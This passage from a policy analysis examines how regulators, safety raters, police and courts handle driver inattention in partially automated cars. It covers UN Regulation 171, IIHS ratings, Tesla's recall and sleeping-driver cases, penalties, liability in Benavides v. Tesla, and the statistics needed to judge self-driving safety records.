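The 02 series also tightens monitoring requirements, but delegates disagreed about whether that was enough. At a January 2026 meeting (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026), Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier series was safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the task force replied that each series added new uses and wasn't meant to fix safety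 defects in the previous one.

That reply doesn't answer the question. If regulators widen what a system may do, they need to know how drivers behaved under the narrower rules, and the chair of the meeting eventually invited delegations to send safety data. Dropping the hands-on requests also leaves most of the monitoring to the camera, just as the car starts performing manoeuvres that need closer supervision.

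Two other UN regulations deal with wider uses of the same sensors. No. 182 covers systems that warn drowsy drivers, and No. 183 covers systems that warn distracted ones. Regulators adopted both in March 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026) lists 20 October 2026 as their expected effective date. Both concern warnings and do not replace the assisted stop in Regulation No. 171.

### Safety ratings and China's standard

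Ratings can lead manufacturers to do more than the law requires. In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in Level 2 systems. It rated 11 of the 14 systems poor, two marginal and one, Teammate on the Lexus LS, acceptable (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024).

IIHS engineers ran the tests on a closed track where possible. They recorded what each system did when the camera couldn't see the driver's face, when the driver looked down, and when the driver's hands were off the wheel. For hands-free systems, the driver also held a foam block the size of a phone, to test whether the system detected that the driver's hands were busy. No system passed every test. Ford's two systems came closest, but neither detected the foam block. Mercedes-Benz's system had no driver camera.

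The engineers then measured how the car responded when the driver stayed inattentive. IIHS sets looser deadlines than Regulation No. 171 but a stricter lockout.

| Requirement | IIHS | UN Regulation No. 171, eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in two forms, such as light and sound | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Further escalation | 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Car begins to slow or stop | 35 seconds | 18 seconds |
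| Lockout for the rest of the drive | After one emergency slowdown | At the latest after a second response |

IIHS also wants the car to call for help. Only General Motors' Super Cruise met all the requirements for emergencies, and three systems took no emergency action.

Four systems met the deadlines for reminders. When the test driver looked away and held the foam block, Teammate gave its first alerts after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven systems hadn't given a warning in two forms after 15 seconds. The limits of the technology hardly excuse these failures, because other cars on sale at the time met the deadlines. IIHS noted that every category had at least one system that did well and that some manufacturers might need only a software update.

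A system's overall grade may not show a rule-maker how well it monitors the driver. IIHS's *partial automation safeguards* lists the grades by category. Ford's BlueCruise has an acceptable grade for monitoring and a good one for reminders, but a poor grade overall. It also has a poor grade for safety features, a category that includes whether the automation works with the seat belt unfastened or emergency braking switched off. Super Cruise has a poor grade for monitoring and a marginal grade overall. The list still showed the 2024 results in January 2026, so it is of little use for judging cars with newer software. The two Tesla systems, both rated poor, ran software from before the company's December 2023 recall.

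Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives cars star ratings for safety, reorganised its ratings for 2026 and counts driver monitoring towards a part called "Safe Driving". Its tests cover drowsiness, long looks away from the road, and repeated short glances at something like a phone. Testing for short glances is useful because a driver can be badly distracted without looking away for five seconds at a time. Star ratings affect sales, so manufacturers have a reason to do well, but they can still sell a car with poor monitoring.

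In January 2026, China's representative told the UN meeting that China was still developing a national standard for Level 2 systems and was watching Regulation No. 171 closely. The mandatory standard that China published on 30 July 2026, GB 44721-2026, covers Levels 3 and 4, according to Digital Trends (2026), and takes effect in July 2027. It shouldn't serve as a model for monitoring Level 2 drivers, because their job is different.

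### Whether reminders work

Ratings and regulations mostly test whether a car gives a timely reminder to pay attention, and don't test whether the driver keeps paying attention after silencing it.

The most direct evidence comes from an IIHS and MIT trial with 14 Tesla drivers. Escalated prompts fell by 64% because drivers answered the first prompts sooner, but the drivers also looked away from the road more. The fall therefore doesn't show that they were paying more attention, though a manufacturer could present it as a success. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, blamed the design, saying that if a car trains people to think that attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do that.

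The Volvo trial, with 29 drivers, supports the same conclusion, even though Pilot Assist required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, as IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology* (2024) notes. CleanTechnica's *IIHS Study Highlights Risk Of Using Driver Assistance Technology* (2024) quotes Ian Reagan, who led the study, as saying that the technology "was linked to more distraction for all three" groups. His description fits the second fortnight, but in the first it held for only one group.

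Neither trial shows that reminders are useless. All the Teslas gave reminders, so the researchers couldn't measure how distracted the same people would have been without them, which might have been much more. Both cars also judged attention mainly by the steering wheel. A camera checks for something closer to the behaviour the law requires, because the driver has to at least look at the road to stop a warning.

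On Volvo's test track, reminders also made drivers look up, but many still crashed. The evidence that reminders limit how long drivers look away is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they keep drivers ready to intervene.

### Tesla's recall and its remedy

Tesla has sold Level 2 automation to more people than any American competitor, and regulators have examined its driver monitoring for five years. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit stopped emergency vehicles. According to Digital Trends, the investigation started with 11 crashes at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones, and covered about 765,000 cars.

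In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls were insufficient to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. It sent the cars a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, made the steering assistance simpler to switch on and off, and added checks on the driver. The update could also suspend the steering assistance for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged.

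In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. The agency cited its own tests of updated cars and crashes that happened after cars had received the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. An over-the-air update can reach nearly every car within weeks, so a recall can look complete long before anyone knows whether drivers behave differently.

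#### Looser warnings

Autopilot is separate from Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which also works on city streets. Tesla now calls it "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the driver has to watch the road throughout. Since 2024, Tesla has checked this mainly with a cabin camera, and drivers whose eyes the camera can see no longer need to keep tugging at the wheel. On its own, that change was reasonable, because it removed a prompt that had annoyed attentive drivers and that the IIHS trial suggests inattentive ones had learned to satisfy.

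It also made the camera much more important. According to Tesla's own manual, the camera-based monitoring doesn't work in some conditions, including poor lighting.

In December 2025, someone asked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, whether drivers could text while using FSD. He replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". But texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every American state.

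A long look away is less dangerous on an empty road than on a busy street, but a monitor that relaxed in light traffic would rely on the software to decide when it needs less watching. A Level 2 driver is there to catch errors that the software doesn't expect. Such a monitor might have let the safety driver in Tempe look down just before the crash.

NHTSA had already asked Tesla about such adjustments while investigating alleged traffic violations, such as driving through red lights. In a letter dated 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked how FSD monitors attention and hand position, and whether it changes its monitoring thresholds or alert timing according to the driving environment. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla thought an attentive driver could have intervened in each alleged violation. That is the right question for a supervised system, since a car that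 gives no sign of its next move may leave even a careful driver too little time to intervene.

A separate federal investigation covers how FSD handles glare, fog and dust. In March 2026, NHTSA, which had identified nine crashes, upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that FSD failed to detect the poor visibility and didn't warn drivers until just before impact. Tesla told the agency that a software update would have affected about a third of the crashes. Better driver monitoring wouldn't fix this defect, although an attentive driver might notice the fog first.

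### Reports of sleeping drivers

In 2026, NBC News identified 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, cited the videos in a letter to the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, on 9 September.

*Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), from Raja Krishnamoorthi's office, also describes messages that Tesla reportedly began showing drivers in an earlier software update. One read, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". Krishnamoorthi objected that the car was recommending a system that needs constant supervision to a driver it had just found less able to supervise. Tesla could reply that a drowsy driver will keep driving anyway and may be safer with help staying in the lane. But the research on monitoring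 suggests that tired people find it harder to stay awake when they have less to do, and a message telling the driver to stop and rest would avoid this problem.

The videos are poor evidence of how often people sleep at the wheel. Forty-three is a small number compared with the millions of cars that have the software, and nobody knows how many sleeping drivers went unfilmed. Some of the drivers may have been pretending. A short clip also can't show how long the driver had been asleep or whether the car sounded an alarm a few seconds later. But the videos give regulators a reason to ask Tesla for its records, which could settle these points.

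Krishnamoorthi asked how NHTSA rated Tesla's cabin camera, how many crashes since January 2024 had involved inattentive or drowsy drivers, and what findings would lead the agency to treat weak monitoring as a safety defect. The last question matters most for a rule-maker because the United States relies heavily on investigating problems after cars are on the road. Without a stated threshold, a manufacturer can't know in advance how good its monitoring has to be.

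The congressman asked the Department of Transportation for a written answer by 30 September. It is unclear whether the department gave one. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* said the letter would probably have little effect, because letters from Congress rarely get a federal agency to act by themselves.

### The crash in Fairfield

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, where the California Highway Patrol was dealing with an earlier fatal crash. Cones, flares and emergency lights marked the closure. The car struck a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside.

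The driver, who was 22, reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD switched on. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not independently confirmed this, and the Highway Patrol had not released the car's model or software version, so the claim about FSD rested mainly on the driver's word. He may have been right, but a driver who has just hit a police car has a reason to mention the software, and someone who was asleep can't be sure what the car was doing at the moment of impact. Similarly, after a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fullerton, California, in June 2024, its driver said he had been using "self-drive" mode while on his phone, but the police didn't confirm which system, if any, was on.

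If the Fairfield driver's account is accurate, the software drove into a closure that a person would have recognised from the flares and lights, and the monitor either didn't detect that he was asleep or didn't stop the car in time. Under the timings in Regulation No. 171, a car that detected his eyes were off the road would have begun its response within 18 seconds. If FSD was off, the crash was an ordinary case of a driver falling asleep and has no bearing on Tesla's monitoring.

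Investigators could use the car's data to determine which account is true. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash under investigation, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline was to include the status of the automation, the system's classification of the driver's attention, whether it had detected hands on the wheel, and every alert. A rule could require every supervised car to store this data after a crash and its manufacturer to give it to investigators promptly. The police would then not have to rely only on the memory of a man who says he was asleep.

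## Penalties for inattention

Driver-monitoring systems miss some lapses and drivers ignore some warnings, so lawmakers also rely on punishment. The penalties range from losing the automation for the rest of a trip to going to prison, and who imposes them, and on what evidence, depends on the penalty.

| Sanction | Who imposes it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the automation | Manufacturer, through the car's software | The monitor classifies the driver as inattentive |
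| Citation | Police, then a court if the driver contests it | An officer sees the lapse or learns of it after a crash |
| Licence suspension | Licensing authority or court | Enough points, or a serious enough offence |
| Criminal conviction | Prosecutor and court | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, usually of recklessness or gross negligence |
| Civil damages | Court, often with a jury | Somebody suffers harm and sues |
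| Notice or permit limit | Police and the DMV, in California | An autonomous vehicle breaks traffic law or endangers the public |

Damages, notices and permit limits can reach the company that built the system. The other sanctions fall on the driver.

### Tickets and licence points

In November 2026, an Ontario Provincial Police officer saw a driver asleep in a Tesla on Highway 417 in Ottawa during rush hour. Police charged the driver with careless driving, which carries a fine of up to C$490 and six demerit points on conviction, according to Global News' *Tesla driver found asleep on Highway 417 during Ottawa rush hour*. If the case goes to court, the maximum penalty rises to a C$2,000 fine, six months in jail and a two-year licence suspension, according to Pplware's *Condutores de Teslas têm sido apanhados a dormir no trânsito?*.

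Careless driving is a general offence under Ontario's Highway Traffic Act. It applies to anyone who drives without due care and attention, so the police don't have to prove that the automation was on. A rule-maker whose traffic code already contains such an offence may not need a new one for supervising drivers.

Police in British Columbia have used a similar offence. Western Standard's *Tesla driver accused of sleeping behind wheel diverts BC police* reports that in August 2026, an officer in Langley abandoned a priority call to stop a Tesla after seeing the driver with his eyes closed and both hands off the wheel. The driver denied being asleep but received a C$368 fine for driving without due care and attention.

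Drivers often dispute what the officer saw. In March, the same force stopped a woman who said she had "zoned out" but had stayed alert with her hands on the wheel. Police video did not support her account, according to The Canadian Press' *Tesla driver in BC was caught 'literally asleep at the wheel'* (2026). Without the video, a court would have had to choose between her word and the officer's.

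American police also rely on general traffic law. In May 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a stopped fire truck in South Jordan, Utah, while the Tesla's driver was looking at her phone. Police cited her for failing to keep a proper lookout. In August 2020, a driver in Nash County, North Carolina, was watching a film on his phone when his Tesla, also on Autopilot, hit a deputy sheriff's parked car. The state's Highway Patrol charged him with watching television while driving and with breaking the law that requires drivers to move over for stopped emergency vehicles.

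Reckless driving is a more serious charge, and in California it requires "willful or wanton disregard" for safety, which is more than a lapse of attention. The California Highway Patrol arrested a man for reckless driving in May 2021 after officers saw him riding in the back seat of a Tesla with nobody at the wheel.

Licence points may worry a driver more than the fine does. In Ontario, a fully licensed driver faces a 30-day suspension at 15 points, so the Ottawa driver's six points alone would not lead to one. A suspension is also a broad penalty for this offence, because it stops people from driving by hand, which they may do well.

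### Criminal charges

Prosecutors generally bring criminal charges only when somebody died or easily could have. In 2020, police in Alberta found a Tesla driver asleep at about 150 km/h with Autopilot on. Nobody was hurt, but police charged him with dangerous driving, a crime under Canadian law, according to Pplware.

In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot left a motorway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged its driver with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023.

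An Arizona grand jury charged the safety driver in the Tempe crash with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser crime, endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide how to divide the blame between her and Uber. Prosecutors in another Arizona county had concluded in 2019 that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable.

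The authorities had not announced any charges over the Fairfield crash when Hindustan Times published *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep*. If the driver fell asleep, as he said, a prosecutor would probably have to show that he ignored an obvious risk beforehand, for instance by setting off exhausted and counting on the car to drive.

### What a fine costs per hour

A fine deters a driver only if the driver expects to pay it. A simple way to estimate its weight is to spread it over the hours in which the driver isn't watching:

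*expected cost per inattentive hour = fine × stops per inattentive hour*

Suppose the police stop and fine a driver once in every 10,000 hours of inattention. This rate is invented, but the real one is probably also low, because police rarely see into a passing car. With a fine of C$490, the expected cost is about five cents an hour, which many people would pay to be able to answer messages.

A legislature could raise the cost to C$1 an hour by increasing the fine to C$10,000, or the police could do so by stopping drivers once every 490 hours with the fine unchanged. The two changes are equivalent in the formula, but research on deterrence suggests they would have different effects.

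Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed that research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment. Speed cameras, for example, make a fine more likely without making it larger. A 2010 Cochrane review of 35 studies found that crashes fell near the cameras. Fatal and serious crashes fell by 11% to 44%, although the quality of the studies was only moderate.

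There is less evidence that punishment must also be swift. A programme in Hawaii that gave people on probation a few days in jail after every violation seemed to reduce reoffending, but a trial of the same approach at four sites on the American mainland found little benefit. Probation is very different from driving, so neither result should carry much weight here.

The five-cent figure leaves out points, higher insurance premiums and the driver's fear of a crash. It is also relevant only when the driver makes a choice. A person who drifts off involuntarily isn't weighing up a fine, so a penalty can influence only earlier decisions, such as whether to set off tired. A likely penalty has a better chance of preventing a deliberate act, such as picking up a phone.

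### Losing the automation

A car can monitor its driver for the whole trip, which no police force can do. Suppose a driver values the automation at C$100 a month, or about C$23 a week, and the car withdraws it for a week after every 20 inattentive hours. The expected cost is C$1.15 per inattentive hour, more than 20 times the expected cost of the fine. The penalty also fits the misconduct, because the driver loses only the misused feature and keeps the licence.

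Short lockouts may not be enough to keep drivers attentive. In the IIHS and MIT trial of Autopilot, one driver kept getting locked out, evidently undeterred by losing the feature until the next trip.

Tesla also uses a longer suspension. According to ClubAlfa's *Gli americani e il pisolino al volante* (2026), an article on an Italian car site, five "strikeouts" suspend Full Self-Driving for a week, but each strikeout lapses after three and a half days. If every strikeout expires separately, a driver who earns one a day never has more than four at once, so the suspension never takes effect. Tesla's own account would be better evidence, but a regulator should still ask how quickly strikes expire as well as how many a driver is allowed.

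The manufacturer that sells the feature also decides how long a lockout lasts. Customers who lose something they paid for will complain, so the company has a reason to keep suspensions short. A rule could prevent this by setting a minimum, such as a week's suspension after a second lockout within a month. The rule should also apply the suspension to the driver, not the car, so that a family sharing a car doesn't lose the feature because of one member.

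Monitors raise false alarms, so some lockouts will be mistaken. Drivers should be able to contest them, but a full hearing seems unnecessary when the penalty is a week of driving by hand. Missed lapses are harder to correct. A lockout is certain only if the monitor detects the lapse, and the Ottawa officer saw a driver with closed eyes in a car that was still driving. Police stops remain useful for catching drivers the monitor misses.

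### The moral crumple zone

Nearly all these penalties fall on the person at the wheel. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that this person is often the wrong target. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people blame a human operator for an accident when the operator had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

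Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel made it seem closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening and made the accident worse, and they received much of the blame. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude. They lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Elish argues that in both cases the public focused on the last people to touch the controls and overlooked the design that had left them confused or out of practice.

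Her argument fits supervised driving well. The driver has perhaps three seconds to correct a mistake that the manufacturer's engineers had years to prevent. The manufacturer also decides how often the car makes mistakes, what warnings it gives and how dull supervising it becomes.

The Tempe case fits the argument only in part. An attentive person could probably have avoided the crash, so the safety driver had real control. But Uber's decisions about staffing, oversight and braking also contributed. The driver was the only one convicted of a crime, which can seem lopsided even to someone who thinks she deserved punishment.

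#### The case for blaming the driver

Defenders of driver responsibility can argue that a person who switches on a Level 2 system has accepted a duty to watch. After the Fairfield crash, the California Highway Patrol said that "technology does not relieve drivers of their responsibility", according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. If nobody enforces that duty, more drivers will ignore it and hit people who never agreed to the risk.

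The limits of human attention don't excuse a driver who chose to be distracted. Courts punish drunk drivers for the earlier decision to drink and drive, even though they can't react properly by the time they crash. A driver who starts a television show before setting off likewise makes a free choice with a foreseeable result.

This comparison also suggests that the law should punish drivers for giving up supervision, but not for supervising as imperfectly as most people would. The threat of punishment can discourage choices such as holding a phone, climbing into the back seat or defeating the monitor. It is much less likely to prevent slow reactions. A fine would hardly have made the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track understand sooner that the car wasn't going to brake.

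Elish's objection still applies to the question of who else should be penalized, because punishing the driver does not correct a design that makes it easy for thousands of other drivers to stop paying attention.

### Dividing the liability

Civil law can divide responsibility more finely than criminal law because a civil court can assign percentages of fault. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Phil Koopman propose rules for dividing fault this way in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023). The title refers to cars in which a person and software share the driving.

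Widen and Koopman want courts to treat the automation as a "computer driver" and ask whether it drove as carefully as a competent person would have. If it didn't, the manufacturer would be liable for negligence, much as an employer is liable for a careless employee. A victim who sues a manufacturer now usually has to prove that the product was defective, which can require expensive experts and access to the company's software. Under the proposal, proving that the car ran a red light could be enough.

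To give the driver time to take over, the manufacturer would remain liable for at least ten seconds after a takeover request. Otherwise a car could hand over control one second before a crash, and its manufacturer could say that a human was driving. Regulation No. 157 normally allows the driver the same amount of time.

When a person has to supervise continuously, the driver may be negligent for not watching, and the manufacturer may be negligent for monitoring the driver poorly or expecting reactions that an ordinary person can't manage. Holding both responsible would answer much of Elish's complaint without excusing a driver who watches television.

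The proposal works best when the car issues a takeover request, because the driver's reaction can be timed from it. A Level 2 car may not issue one, so lawyers would still argue about when the driver should have noticed the problem and how quickly an ordinary person would have reacted. Britain's user-in-charge immunity avoids that argument, but only for cars that nobody needs to watch.

### Benavides v. Tesla

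A Florida jury has considered driver inattention under existing law. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

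McGee settled separately with the victims' side. The case against Tesla went to trial in federal court in Miami, where McGee testified that he had trusted the car to brake. Tesla pointed out that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla had to pay only its share, about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

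The trial judge let the verdict stand, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. It argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 9 November 2026). A manufacturers' association that supports Tesla says the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026).

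The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If that is right, McGee's recklessness is a poor defence for Tesla, because Tesla had helped to encourage it. The jury's division of fault is consistent with McGee having driven recklessly and the car having made it easier to do so.

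The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to cancel the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. They say Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's $43 million in compensatory damages, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million.

They also argue that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers argues instead that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have obvious interests, and a single verdict still under appeal can't settle the matter. But unlike any traffic fine, $243 million is large enough to change how a company weighs driver monitoring.

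Lawsuits set standards slowly, and this appeal was still pending more than seven years after the crash. The 33% allocation of fault also binds nobody else, and another jury could divide the fault quite differently on similar facts. Some legislators would rather set the rules in advance. A bill in Florida would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, including by restricting punitive damages, but it died in committee in March 2026.

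### California's notices to companies

When nobody is in the driver's seat, the police have no driver to cite. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, watched a driverless Waymo make an illegal U-turn and could not write a ticket. The DMV explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that state law required officers to issue citations to a licensed person.

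Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees an autonomous vehicle break traffic law while its automation is on has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. Under *California Vehicle Code section 38752*, the notice must identify the alleged violation, the time and place, and the car's number plate. The definition isn't limited to empty cars, so it seems to also cover a prototype with a test driver.

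California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes what happens after a traffic stop. The officer tells the car's remote operator about the notice of noncompliance and leaves it with the registration papers in the car, or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the car's driving seemed dangerous. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

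The statute sets the deadline at 72 hours after the officer issues the notice, unless the DMV sets another period, but the DMV's memo counts the 72 hours from receipt. The memo doesn't define receipt for a paper notice left in an empty car. Sending an electronic copy straight to the DMV would avoid this problem, and the department would not have to depend on the company to report itself.

A notice doesn't create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it. The DMV then reviews the incident. If the manufacturer can't correct the fault, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the manufacturer's permit, according to Jacobs in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*.

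According to Land Line, critics noticed early on that the statute didn't specify consequences for companies that received a notice or failed to report one. The DMV's rules have since filled much of that gap, but a notice still carries no fine. Wheelfront, a car blog, compares a notice to a formal complaint. Koopman is less troubled by the lack of a fine. He told Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that several hundred dollars means little to a big company and that the important question is what happens afterwards.

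Koopman's point is persuasive about small fines. But if a notice has no automatic consequence, any penalty is left to the DMV's discretion, and research on deterrence suggests that penalties work better when people can expect them. The department could make its response more predictable by publishing each company's number of notices per million miles and stating the rate above which it will restrict a permit.

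#### Limits on a permit

The California DMV says its permit rules let it restrict a fleet's size, hours or roads, or require a test driver in the car, without fully suspending the permit. The department normally gives 30 days' written notice before suspending a permit, but it can impose restrictions immediately if the cars pose an "imminent hazard".

The California DMV used that power on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. On 5 November, three driverless Waymos had entered a construction zone on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another had tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Similar incidents had occurred in May, and Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in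 June to correct the fault.

Waymo said the recent construction zone incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company also suspended paid freeway rides in its other markets but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The California ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. For a business that sells rides, losing the freeways is a far heavier penalty than a traffic fine, and it also removes the danger while engineers work on the software.

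None of this applies to a Level 2 car, which California doesn't count as an autonomous vehicle. If a Tesla on Full Self-Driving runs a red light, the police can cite the person at the wheel, but they can't send a notice to Tesla, even if the same software might make the same mistake in thousands of other cars. Extending the notices to Level 2 would give the DMV a record of such mistakes. Officers would first need a reliable way to tell whether the automation was on, such as a record from the car, because a driver facing a ticket has an incentive to blame the software.

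## Deciding when the safety record justifies less supervision

California's DMV can require a company to put test drivers back in its cars if the cars perform badly. Deciding when to remove the driver is harder because officials have to predict how the car will perform without one. Kansas and Arkansas base the decision on a number of months, and lawmakers could also require that those months pass without serious harm. The decision would then depend on the car's record rather than the company's promises. But officials could still approve a dangerous car or delay a safe one, depending on what they count and over how many miles.

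### What counts as serious harm

A workable definition of serious harm is a crash in which anyone, inside or outside the car, dies or suffers an injury that police record as incapacitating. Waymo uses this definition for the "serious injury or worse" category in its published safety data. American police grade injuries on a common scale, so the same count exists for human drivers. The definition has to include deaths, because otherwise a car whose crashes killed people would look safer than one whose crashes seriously injured them.

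Counting airbag deployments is a useful compromise between counting only deaths and counting every crash. Airbag deployments are more common than serious injuries, and nobody has to judge how badly someone is hurt. Deaths are so rare that a small fleet would have to drive for centuries before its death count showed how safe it was. A count of every crash includes many scrapes. In 41% of the crashes Waymo has to report, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the collision changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers often don't report such crashes, and NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about roughly a third of the crashes that injure someone.

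It is harder to decide whether to count only the crashes that self-driving cars cause. By 2016, Google's cars had been in more than a dozen crashes, and the company blamed humans for all of them. Fortune (2016) reported this alongside an analysis by Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan, who found that self-driving cars were nearly five times as likely to crash. Both claims can be true if other drivers often hit self-driving cars that brake unexpectedly. Counting only at-fault crashes would miss that danger and require someone to assign blame for each crash. It is simpler to count every crash of the chosen severity for both self-driving cars and human drivers.

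The count should be per mile, because a company can go six months without an incident by leaving its cars parked. Even a busy small programme doesn't drive far. Three cars, the most Arkansas allows in a programme, would cover about 54,000 miles in six months if each drove 100 miles a day.

Officials also have to compare a company's record with the national rate of crashed vehicles, not the rate of crashes, because the record counts each of the company's cars that crashes. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving about 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, or one crashed vehicle every 300,000 miles. If officials used 1.9 by mistake, a fleet that crashed as often as everyone else would look nearly 80% worse than average.

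The choice of roads affects crash rates even more. On ordinary city streets, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.39 vehicles in serious-harm crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. A company whose cars matched the local human crash rate could cut its own rate by about three quarters by moving from San Francisco to Phoenix. The benchmark therefore has to come from the roads where the company collected its miles, and the record is good evidence only for similar roads.

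### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a car has serious crashes at a true rate of *r* per mile and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is:

*chance of a clean record = (1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)*

The regulator sees a clean record and wants to know how high *r* could still be. A common standard is 95% confidence, which rules out any rate that would have given less than a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting that chance, e^(−rn), equal to 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, or about 3. The highest rate not ruled out is therefore about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

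California now uses 50,000 miles as a minimum testing distance. If a car covers that distance without a crash, the rule of three excludes only rates above one crash per 16,700 miles. The average human-driven vehicle is in a police-reported crash once every 300,000 miles, so the car could still crash up to 18 times as often. A car with five times the average crash rate would have a 44% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash. Driving that far without a death provides almost no evidence about the car's rate of fatal crashes.

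In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far a self-driving car would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

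The rate has since risen and fallen again. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025, down from 1.19 the year before. At 1.10, the requirement is 272 million miles, almost the same as in 2016. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports NHTSA's estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 294 million. But the first half of 2025 also had a lower rate (1.05) than the whole year, so the full-year figure is the safer benchmark.

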